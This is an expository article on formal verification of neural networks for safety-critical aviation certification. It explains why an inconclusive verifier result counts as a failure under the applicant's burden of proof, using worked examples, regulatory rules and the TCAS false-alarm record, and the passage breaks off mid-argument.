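# Why an inconclusive verifier result counts as a failure in safety-critical certification

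## What a verifier can answer and what "unknown" means

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some range. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, and a network that reads continuous quantities such as speeds and distances has infinitely many inputs. Testing is good enough for most uses, but the authority that approves a product may ask for more when a component keeps aircraft apart or steers a car. Since about 2017, programs called verifiers have supplied proofs of this kind for small but realistic networks.

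A verifier often stops without finding either a proof or an example of failure. A certification process that demands proof then rejects the component, even if the network is safe. This suggests that a verifier that always reached an answer would make certified products cheaper and more capable, but no safer. Whether that is right depends on what a verifier's answers mean.

### Networks and properties

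A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes what comes out through a fixed activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so it is always in one of two phases, *active* or *inactive*. If the phase of every ReLU in a network is fixed, the network computes a linear function. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and the exact methods described below all rely on this.

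A neural network can be hard to understand by inspection even when it has only a few neurons. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, draws two networks of the same shape, with three hidden neurons each. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig says only that its function is "less clear".

A property is a precise statement about what such a network does over a region of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input $x$ lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every output in which the correct label scores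 highest. This property is called *robustness*, and it is the one researchers study most. Engineers who know the application supply other properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft: if another aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own, the network never advises "clear of conflict". This property rules out only that advice and doesn't specify which way to turn.

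### Three verdicts

A property is either true or false, but a verifier has three possible verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region. "Counterexample" means that the verifier has found an input in the region for which the network's output breaks the property, and it returns that input. "Unknown" means that the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

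That last verdict can have several causes. The program's approximations may have been too coarse, or the run may have hit its time or memory limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sorts inconclusive runs into timeout, out of memory, unknown and error, and reports that many tools return one of the last two when a network uses a mathematical function they don't support. The distinction usually doesn't matter to someone waiting for a proof. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual competition, which ignores it. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout, error or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than about a 94% chance of being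 right, so "unknown" is usually the sensible result to return without a proof or counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The competition's organisers do this, and when two tools disagree they put the burden of proof on the one reporting a violation. Rounding complicates the check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has to satisfy the original specification exactly in a fixed software environment before it can overrule another tool's proof. A near miss, within 0.0001 on the output side, still earns points but cannot overrule a proof. A proof is harder to check, because running the network cannot confirm it, no matter how many inputs are tried.

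### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

For negative $x$, both ReLUs are inactive and $y = 0$. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active, so $y = x$. Above 0.5, both are active and $y = x - 2(x - 0.5) = 1 - x$. The output climbs from 0 to its true maximum of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls back to 0. So the property "$y$ is at most 0.6" is true, and "$y$ is at most 0.4" is false.

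One can read this off directly for a network with two neurons, but not for one with thousands. Verifiers therefore usually begin with a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce and usually others as well. If the whole relaxed set satisfies the property, the network does too.

The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. Since $x$ lies in [−1, 1], $h_1$ lies in [0, 1]. Since $x - 0.5$ lies in [−1.5, 0.5], $h_2$ lies in [0, 0.5]. The largest value of $y$ compatible with these intervals is 1 − 2·0 = 1. That is twice the true maximum, because no single input gives both $h_1 = 1$, which requires $x = 1$, and $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.5.

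A better relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on its input. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces each ReLU whose input $z$ can have either sign, with bounds $l < 0 < u$, by three linear constraints on its output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph these enclose a triangle. Two of its sides are the bent line of the ReLU itself and the third is the straight line joining its ends, hence the usual name, triangle relaxation. Interval arithmetic supplies the $l$ and $u$. For $h_1$ they are −1 and 1, so the upper constraint is $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$. For $h_2$ only the lower constraints matter, because a large $h_2$ makes $y$ smaller. Together they give

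$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\max(0,\; x - 0.5)$$

The right-hand side rises until $x = 0.5$ and falls after that, so its peak is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A computer finds the same number by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Fast and reliable methods exist for this. The bound is still too high because at $x = 0.5$ the triangle allows $h_1$ to be 0.75, while the real neuron outputs 0.5.

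Now put the two properties to these methods. To prove "$y$ is at most 0.6" a verifier needs an upper bound of 0.6 or less, and it has 1 from intervals and 0.75 from triangles. The verdict is "unknown" both times. For "$y$ is at most 0.4" it is also "unknown" both times. One of these properties is true and the other false, and nothing in the bounds separates them. (Easier questions do get answers: "$y$ is at most 0.8" comes back proved from the triangle relaxation, though not from intervals.)

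### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it reports every true property as proved. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same definitions without the condition about time, and also shows that a verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound for a deployed network, because of rounding. Both relaxations above are sound, since a bound that holds for the larger set holds for the network. Neither is complete, as "$y$ is at most 0.6" shows. A true property that a verifier fails to prove is a *false alarm*.

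Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and one that answers "proved" to everything is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an ordinary search for bad inputs also becomes a complete method if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. It will certify every network that has no bad inputs, but also many whose bad inputs it missed.

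Papers in this field define "complete" differently, so readers should check the definition in each one. Liu and colleagues use two definitions in one survey. Their introduction calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every property that holds. A later chapter requires that it never return "unknown" and that it report a violation only when there is one. The later definition also requires an answer when the property is false, and *E-Globe* (2026) likewise describes complete verifiers as certifying the network or finding a counterexample in every case. The difference matters little in practice, because the exact methods discussed here meet both definitions.

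*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) uses "unsound" for algorithms that can only disprove some false properties. This includes a counterexample search that never returns a wrong result. "False positive" also has different meanings in different papers. In *FAME* (2026), a positive is a certificate, so soundness prevents false positives, whereas in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a positive is an alarm, so completeness prevents them.

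The most harmful confusion in practice is over the word "violated". Some older tools compute a relaxed output set, find that part of it lies outside the permitted set, and report a violation. Liu and colleagues warn that the property may still hold. On the network above, such a tool would report "$y$ is at most 0.6" as violated because the relaxed outputs reach 0.75, even though no input violates the property. A "violated" result that comes without a violating input is no more informative than "unknown" and should be read the same way.

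### Splitting the problem

The standard way to turn "unknown" into a definite answer is *branch and bound*. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier exact verifiers were special cases of it. The procedure keeps a list of undecided cases. It picks one, splits it into smaller cases and computes a new relaxation for each. It removes any case whose bound satisfies the property, and if the list becomes empty, the property is proved. The run ends early if it finds a counterexample, an input on which the network's actual output breaks the property.

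Splitting helps because a relaxation is tighter over a smaller region. Cut the example at $x = 0$. On the left half, [−1, 0], neither ReLU ever has a positive input, so $y$ is exactly 0. On the right half, [0, 1], the first ReLU is active throughout, so $h_1 = x$ with no approximation. The second can still go either way and keeps its triangle, which gives

$$y \le x - 2\max(0,\; x - 0.5) \le 0.5$$

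Both halves stay below 0.6, and "$y$ is at most 0.6" is proved after one cut.

A verifier can refute the property "$y$ is at most 0.4" without any cuts, by evaluating the network at one input. The 2021 paper *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes how verifiers find candidate counterexamples. They solve the linear program, take the input where the relaxed bound is worst, and run the real network on it. The triangle relaxation peaked at $x = 0.5$, and the real network outputs 0.5 there, which exceeds 0.4 and refutes the property.

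| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | "At most 0.6" (true) | "At most 0.4" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound with triangles | 0.5 | proved | counterexample, $x = 0.5$ |

The quality of the relaxation determines how much splitting is needed. If the verifier uses interval arithmetic instead of triangles and cuts each undecided interval at its midpoint, proving "$y$ is at most 0.6" takes five cuts instead of one. The verifier never finishes proving "$y$ is at most 0.5", which is also true, because the piece that starts at $x = 0.5$ and has width $w$ always gets the bound $0.5 + w$, which exceeds 0.5 however small $w$ becomes. So splitting alone doesn't guarantee completeness.

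Splitting on the ReLUs does guarantee that the verifier eventually reaches an answer. The verifier takes a ReLU that could be in either phase and treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases, instead of cutting the input region. (For the first ReLU in the example, this is the same cut, at $x = 0$.) A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once all their phases are fixed, the linear program is exact. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) adds that splitting on ReLUs is far more efficient than cutting the input region when there are many inputs, as with images.

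### Why exact answers are expensive

The number of cases is finite but can be very large. Each undecided ReLU can double it, so $n$ of them can produce $2^n$ cases. The two-neuron network has four combinations of phases, one of which is impossible because $x$ can't be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

No verifier goes through all of those. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the work that first proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on the size of the permitted perturbation as well as the size of the network. When the perturbation is small enough, most ReLUs stay in one phase across the input region, so there is little to split. If $x$ in the example ranged only from −1 to −0.1, interval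 arithmetic would already be exact.

Better algorithms will probably not remove the worst case, however. Verification is a single linear program for a network without ReLUs, but adding them makes the question "does some input break the property?" NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

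Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps. They used the violating input as the certificate for a "yes" without showing that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) instead used the list of ReLU phases as the certificate, because a linear program can check the rest once the phases are given. They also repaired the hardness proof, which turns a logical formula into a network that has an input with the target output exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast exact verifier could therefore also quickly determine whether a formula of any size can be satisfied.

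Verification can remain hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness, although the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep networks with four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1 are also hard to verify. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer and open with two or three.

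They also prove that deciding whether every input satisfies the property is coNP-complete in the same setting. A "no" answer has a short certificate, namely a counterexample, but nobody knows of an equally short certificate for "yes" that works in general. Likewise, in the small example, one evaluation refuted "$y$ is at most 0.4", while the proof of "$y$ is at most 0.6" had to account for the whole interval.

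All of this concerns one pass through a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each decision affects the next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show that it is undecidable whether a network of width 4 ever reaches a forbidden region when it feeds its output back into itself for an unlimited number of steps. No verifier can be both sound and complete for such properties, however long it runs. A verifier can be complete for a single pass or a fixed number of steps, and tool builders' claims of completeness refer to those cases.

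### "Unknown" from a complete verifier

Those claims also include the condition "given enough time". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the description of PyRAT, a French verifier whose developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false, given enough time. The competition limits the time for each problem, and the limits for one set of problems may add up to at most six hours, so a set of 100 problems could have 3.6 minutes each. If branch and bound still has cases to check when the time runs out, the verdict is "unknown", even if the tool is complete in theory.

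When branch and bound times out, its "unknown" differs from the one that a relaxation returns, because more time or faster hardware might settle it. Running the triangle relaxation on the example for another week would produce 0.75 again. Branch and bound may need one more cut to reach a proof, or $2^{200}$ more, and usually nobody can tell which. *E-Globe* presents a method that is formally incomplete but decides nearly all instances in practice. An applicant with a deadline could reasonably prefer it to a complete verifier that times out on half of them.

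## Why certification treats "unknown" as a failure

When certification relies on proof, an "unknown" counts much like a failed test because aviation law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. An authority can withhold approval without finding anything wrong with the product.

### What the applicant has to show

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which in the United States comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Section 21.20 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the applicant to "show compliance with all applicable requirements", to tell the FAA how it has done so, and to certify in writing that it has complied. Under section 21.21, the applicant submits the design, test reports and computations to show compliance. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it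 doesn't meet and give an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. Section 21.33, in the code's online edition (eCFR), requires the applicant to carry out every inspection and test needed to determine compliance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works under similar rules, which it publishes with its own guidance under the heading *21.A.11 Scope*. Point 21.A.20 requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with the agreed requirements, then declare both that it has done so and that "no feature or characteristic has been identified that may make the product unsafe".

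An applicant whose verifier has timed out can honestly declare that it knows of no unsafe feature, but it can't declare compliance if its case depends on the missing proof. A counterexample also rules out declaring compliance, but whether it reveals an unsafe feature depends on the property. A collision-avoidance network that advises "clear of conflict" with another aircraft dead ahead is plainly unsafe. An image classifier that changes its answer only under more noise than its camera ever produces may be safe, in which case the property was stricter than necessary.

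EASA asks for the second declaration because a product can comply with the requirements and still be unsafe. It explains in its guidance that safety-related events happen even to products whose makers have fully demonstrated compliance, partly because the requirements can miss existing risks.

### When a missing proof is a missing demonstration

Neither set of rules requires a mathematical proof. EASA expects each compliance document to state that it "provides the proof of compliance for which it has been created", but the document can be a test report, a drawing or a calculation. The applicant proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement in a *certification programme*, and EASA must accept it. So an inconclusive verifier result counts as a failure only where the programme relies on formal proof, because the applicant then has no finished demonstration to submit, however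 many tests the network has passed.

The applicant also has to report difficulties that appreciably affect its earlier assumptions. EASA gives sharply reduced margins on pass–fail criteria as an example. An inconclusive verifier result would seem to qualify if the programme had assumed that the property was provable. The applicant can then propose a different means of compliance, but EASA may reconsider how closely to supervise the work.

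A missing proof doesn't end the application. Under the European rules, an application for a large aeroplane stays valid for five years and most others for three, and the American periods are much the same. If the evidence is still missing when the time runs out, the applicant can reapply or ask for an extension, possibly under newer requirements. "Not shown to comply" describes the evidence so far, so it can change without any changes to the aircraft, whereas more computing time won't change a finding that the aircraft itself is unsafe.

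EASA is similarly cautious about applicants it doesn't know. It decides how closely to check each part of a project by estimating how likely the applicant is to have overlooked a non-compliance. The estimate depends on the organisation's past performance and on whether the item is novel or complex. EASA treats "unknown" performance the same as low performance, and in either case rates the likelihood as high if the item is both novel and complex. If a failure of the item could also contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic event, the item goes in the highest of four risk classes. A newcomer's first neural network in a critical function would probably be in this class, for which EASA typically reviews a large amount of the data and takes part in many of the tests.

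### What the standards demand of a verification tool

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Brown, Delseny and colleagues at Airbus, NASA and elsewhere described the supplement while it was being developed. They wanted to make formal methods a recognised way of producing certification evidence. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the supplement greatly improved the prospects for using formal methods this way, but applicants would probably need more guidance. NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help provide it.

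According to *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, DO-333 requires a formal analysis method to be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". The definition doesn't require the method to be complete.

The rules for approving the tools themselves have the same bias. If an applicant wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it, the tool may need *qualification*, a separate process that establishes how far it can be trusted. DO-178C defines when a tool needs qualification, and its companion document, DO-330, describes how to do it. The criteria in DO-178C cover tools that could insert an error into the flight software, such as code generators, and verification tools that could fail to detect one. They are stricter for a verification tool if the applicant also uses its results to justify skipping other work.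 None of the criteria covers a tool that reports an error where there is none.

In qualifying a neural network verifier, the mistake that matters is reporting a property as "proved" when it is false. NASA has published the results of a two-year project on qualifying formal-methods tools under DO-330. One of the project's main tasks was to assess theoretical soundness problems in three categories of tool.

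The one-sidedness makes sense given who bears the cost of each mistake. A false alarm costs the applicant time and money, and the applicant has every reason to look for a better tool without a regulator's encouragement. A missed error can kill passengers, who had no say in the choice of tool. (This reasoning leaves out the people who would have benefited from a safe product that never reached the market.)

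### The unfinished rules for learned components

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements first and then write code to meet them. For components that learn from data, the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are preparing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In mid-2025, helicopter and avionics engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer described its progress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The first release was due in mid-2026, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) still called the standard "forthcoming".

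The planned first release of ED-324 covers only less critical functions, those at assurance levels C and D. Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware a level according to how bad a failure could be, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. As of mid-2025, ED-324's drafters had not agreed on any guidance for A or B. EASA will also initially refuse applications whose learned components are at level A or B. It is working on its own formal rules, under task RMT.0742, and its main worry about ED-324 was whether the standard would arrive in time to support them.

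Until those rules exist, applicants in Europe work from an EASA concept paper (Issue 2, March 2024). It sets objectives for the data, the training and the finished model. These include quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises beyond its training data, and evidence that its behaviour stays stable across the whole *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. The FAA instead settles individual cases first, through documents called issue papers, with general standards to follow. It also thinks ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network.

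Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that neither the concept paper nor the draft standard prescribes particular tools or methods. An applicant that never ran a verifier would break no rule in either document, and one whose verifier returned "unknown" would not fail an objective for that reason alone. EASA was still exploring formal analysis of networks as a possible means of compliance when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote.

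An applicant with an inconclusive result still has to meet the objectives. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet them. If they are right, an applicant without a proof needs something else to cover the untested inputs.

EASA would not currently approve a neural network at levels A and B even with a complete set of proofs, so an "unknown" makes no difference there. These levels could well include collision avoidance, the application on which researchers first demonstrated verifiers. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could lead to a catastrophe. A strict rule of "no proof, no approval" therefore follows from the general burden of proof rather than from today's guidance for neural networks, and it applies once an applicant and an authority have agreed that a certain property needs a proof.

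### Why an engineer can't clear the alarm by reading the weights

False alarms are not new in aviation. Astrée, AbsInt's analyser for C programs, looks for errors such as division by zero and overflow. Because it is sound, it sometimes warns about code that has no such errors.

Suppose a program divides by the difference between two sensor readings, and the line above skips the division when the readings are equal. An analyser that tracks only the range of each reading can't prove that the divisor is never zero, so it raises an alarm. An engineer can read the two lines, write down why the division is safe and close the alarm. The engineer could be wrong, but a colleague can check the reasoning against the same lines.

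A neural network has no such lines to read. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives a toy example of a network that helps decide whether an aircraft should land or go around. It has six inputs, including weight, speed and wind, and only twelve ReLUs in four layers. The property to verify is that one of the two outputs always scores higher than the other, so the difference between them must stay positive. Interval arithmetic puts that difference between about −6,171 and 5,000, so the analysis raises an alarm.

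The alarm is false. Most of the excess comes from one neuron in the last hidden layer. Its upper bound of 191 assumes that one neuron in the layer before is at its maximum of 155 while the two beside it are at zero. That can't happen, because all three have only positive weights on their inputs from the layer before them, so inputs that raise one to its maximum also raise the others. Nothing in the alarm shows this, and finding it means working back through the network's arithmetic, even with only twelve neurons. Urban's remedy is a better verifier, with a finer analysis that tracks how each neuron depends on earlier ones.

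Bezzecchi and colleagues list several reasons the usual review methods fail for neural networks. People can't interpret the weights, so they can't trace a requirement to the part of the network that carries it out. Much of the intended behaviour was never written down as a requirement, because the network learned it from data. The standard measure of whether tests have reached every part of a program also fails, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

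An engineer can sometimes clear a false alarm by hand when the network is small. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, a few lines of algebra prove that "$y$ is at most 0.6". The algebra checks the possible phases of each ReLU one by one, as branch and bound does, so the engineer is finishing the verifier's proof by hand. Reviewers of ordinary code can often supply a short reason that the analyser missed, but nobody knows how to do that in general for a network of useful size. A false alarm on such a network therefore tends to stay unresolved until a program proves the property.

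### What an applicant can do about an "unknown"

The obvious response to "unknown" is to try a longer time limit, faster hardware or a different verifier. Using several verifiers makes sense because the applicant needs only one sound verifier to prove the property. If nine sound tools return "unknown" and the tenth returns "proved", the property is true. Extra time helps only with branch and bound, not with a single relaxation.

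The applicant can also split the input region into smaller ones and try to prove the property on each. A verifier that uses branch and bound already does something similar internally, but if the applicant does the splitting and most of the pieces are proved, the applicant knows exactly which parts of the region remain undecided. The pieces must together cover the whole region, so any undecided ones have to be handled another way.

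One option is to give up the inputs on which the verifier was inconclusive and ask for approval over a narrower operating domain. A type certificate includes the product's operating limitations, so such a restriction fits into the existing system. But the restriction depends on where the verifier is weak rather than where the network is risky, so it can exclude safe inputs, as the two-neuron network shows. Interval arithmetic could not prove that $y$ is at most 0.6 for inputs between −1 and 1. If the applicant promises that $x$ will never exceed 0.6, then $h_1$ is at most 0.6 and $h_2$ is at least 0, which proves that $y$ is at most 0.6. The applicant has now given up every input between 0.6 and 1, where the output is always below 0.4. Those outputs are further from the limit than the output at $x = 0.5$, which the applicant keeps.

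Retraining replaces the network with one that is easier to verify but usually performs somewhat worse. It also means repeating some of the earlier work. EASA warns applicants that a design change after a test can invalidate the result and force them to repeat the test. The same must hold for proofs, since a proof about one set of weights does not apply to another.

With a fallback, the applicant keeps the network but stops relying on it wherever the proof is missing. Christensen and colleagues describe a collision avoidance design that uses a stored table instead of the network in every region the verifier could not confirm. The applicant then has to show that the fallback is safe and that the system always switches to it when it should.

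Finally, the applicant can ask the authority to accept other evidence. The American code allows an equivalent level of safety in place of strict compliance. Where a product can't meet the intent of a European specification, EASA may accept mitigating factors as long as the safety objective is met, according to its *21.B.70 Certification specifications*. The FAA regularly describes its own guidance as one acceptable route among several, as in its circular *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011). In the draft of *AC 21-60*, it similarly says it will consider other methods that an applicant proposes. The applicant still has the burden of proof and must show that the substitute is good enough.

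Authorities have approved important systems this way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry, and its successor ACAS X became international standards. Their developers had to test them over a wide range of possible encounters, and the results were crucial in convincing regulators. TCAS consists of hand-written rules, so it is only a partial precedent for a neural network.

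Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works there, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its training data, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. On that basis, the FAA agreed to a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. But Collins had deliberately picked an easy case, since the function is at level D and the pilot can ignore the advice.

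More computing, smaller regions and retraining help only if they end in a proof, and a narrower domain or a fallback keeps the network away from inputs that no proof covers. Approval on other evidence, however, lets the network operate on inputs for which the property is still undecided. The property may hold there, in which case the authority has rightly overlooked a false alarm, or it may fail on an input that neither the verifier nor the tests found.

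## The argument that completeness adds no safety

When an authority rejects every component that lacks a proof, an incomplete verifier seems to disadvantage only the applicant. Meng and colleagues consider it hard for a tool to be sound, complete and reasonably fast, and they find that developers of recent tools usually give up completeness because soundness is "more essential".

### Why neither verifier accepts a violator

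Take a pool of candidate designs for the same job. Let $S$ be the designs that satisfy the property, $A_{\text{inc}}$ the designs that an incomplete verifier proves, and $A_{\text{com}}$ the designs that a complete verifier proves. Both verifiers are sound, so both accepted sets lie inside $S$. Given enough time, the complete verifier proves everything in $S$. Therefore

$$A_{\text{inc}} \subseteq A_{\text{com}} = S$$

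A design that violates the property lies outside $S$, and so outside both accepted sets. Switching to the complete verifier can't keep any more violating designs off the market, because the incomplete one already accepts none. The switch can only add designs that satisfy the property to the accepted set.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 700 of them satisfy the property. The incomplete verifier proves 500 and the complete one proves all 700.

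| | Incomplete verifier | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Designs accepted | 500 | 700 |
| Violators among them | 0 | 0 |
| Designs rejected | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms among them | 200 | 0 |

Two in five of the incomplete verifier's rejections are false alarms. They inconvenience 200 applicants but, by this argument, do not affect safety.

The equality $A_{\text{com}} = S$ depends on unlimited time. With a time limit, a complete verifier proves only part of $S$ and may miss designs that an incomplete verifier can prove. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight verifiers that are all complete in theory. In one set of 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, 1,913 were settled by at least one of the five verifiers that run on CPUs, but only 42 by all five. So even two complete verifiers can each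 prove things that the other misses.

If the applicant runs both verifiers and keeps any proof that either finds, the combined accepted set contains each verifier's own accepted set and still lies inside $S$. Soundness alone guarantees that neither verifier accepts a violator, so time limits don't affect that guarantee.

Getting from "no violators" to "no extra safety" takes four premises:

1. The verifier is sound.
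2. Nobody deploys a component on an "unknown".
3. Whatever does the job instead of a rejected component is at least as safe as that component would have been.
4. A component that satisfies the property is free of the hazard that the property is meant to exclude.

Soundness can fail, for example through rounding errors, and the argument then fails too. The other three premises can fail even when the verifier never gives a wrong result.

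### Deploying on an "unknown"

Certification rules let an authority accept other evidence when a proof is missing. Suppose an authority does this for one in ten of the incomplete verifier's 500 rejections, and the other evidence is worthless. It then approves 50 designs more or less at random, and about 30 of them violate the property. A complete verifier would have produced a counterexample for each of those 30, and few authorities would knowingly approve a component that fails on an input they can replay, so completeness would have kept those designs out of service.

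Real reviewers should do much better than chance. But if they approve 10% of the good designs and only 1% of the violators, they let through 20 good designs and 3 violators, and the argument requires that no violators get through.

An applicant that has seen a verifier reject good networks may also avoid verification altogether and propose testing instead. Any network that violates the safety requirement but passes the tests then reaches the market, even though a sound verifier would have rejected it.

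No authority seems to have run a certification process that depended on a neural network verifier, so evidence on whether frequent false alarms really make people behave like this has to come from other alarms. One well-documented example is the aviation collision-avoidance system TCAS. TCAS II, the version in general use, first gives a traffic advisory, which is a warning to look out for another aircraft. If the threat grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

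According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of TCAS II alerts come from encounters in which the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system, so engineers measure the rate of such alerts when they evaluate a design. Pilots often depart from what TCAS expects. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European programme to modernise air traffic management, concludes that this reduces the system's safety benefit. Distrust is only one possible reason they do so. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS.

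Organisations' responses to the false alerts are better evidence. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some American and international aviation bodies wanted fewer advisories, especially ones that seemed unnecessary. The designers of TCAS had already gone further and switched off resolution advisories near the ground. TCAS II gives none below 900 feet when descending or below 1,100 feet when climbing. Katz and colleagues mention that an early trial with airline pilots led the developers to raise the low-altitude limit on alerts.

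In January 2025, an airliner on its way into Washington collided with an army helicopter below that limit. Wagner (2026) presented the findings on the aircraft's systems to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory. Wagner described the inhibit altitudes as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. When the investigators simulated ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II for airliners, with the limit lowered to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%.

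This is about the closest example of a waiver in the record. Careful engineers with plenty of time gave up some protection because too many of the alarms were false, and that may well have been the right decision for their system. The parallel with certification isn't exact, because a pilot has seconds to react to a TCAS alert, while an engineer has months to deal with an "unknown" and must give written reasons for setting it aside. Careless waivers are therefore likely to be rarer in certification, but negotiated ones may be more common.

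The pressure to waive "unknown" results should also grow as networks improve. In the pool of 1,000, three in five undecided designs are violators, so a reviewer has good reason to take an "unknown" seriously. If better training raised the number of good designs from 700 to 950, and the incomplete verifier still proved five in seven of them, it would accept about 679 designs and reject 321. About 271 of those rejections (84%) would be false alarms, a share similar to that of TCAS. Reviewers would soon learn, correctly, that an "unknown" is usually a false alarm, but about 50 of the rejected designs would still be violators.

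### When the fallback is the greater danger

A rejected component leaves a job undone, and something else has to do it. Let $r$ be the expected harm from using one accepted component over its service life, and $f$ the expected harm from using the fallback instead. If every candidate is either in use or replaced by its fallback, the total harm is

$$H_{\text{inc}} = 500r + 500f, \qquad H_{\text{com}} = 700r + 300f$$

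Subtracting gives the effect of switching to the complete verifier:

$$H_{\text{com}} - H_{\text{inc}} = 200\,(r - f)$$

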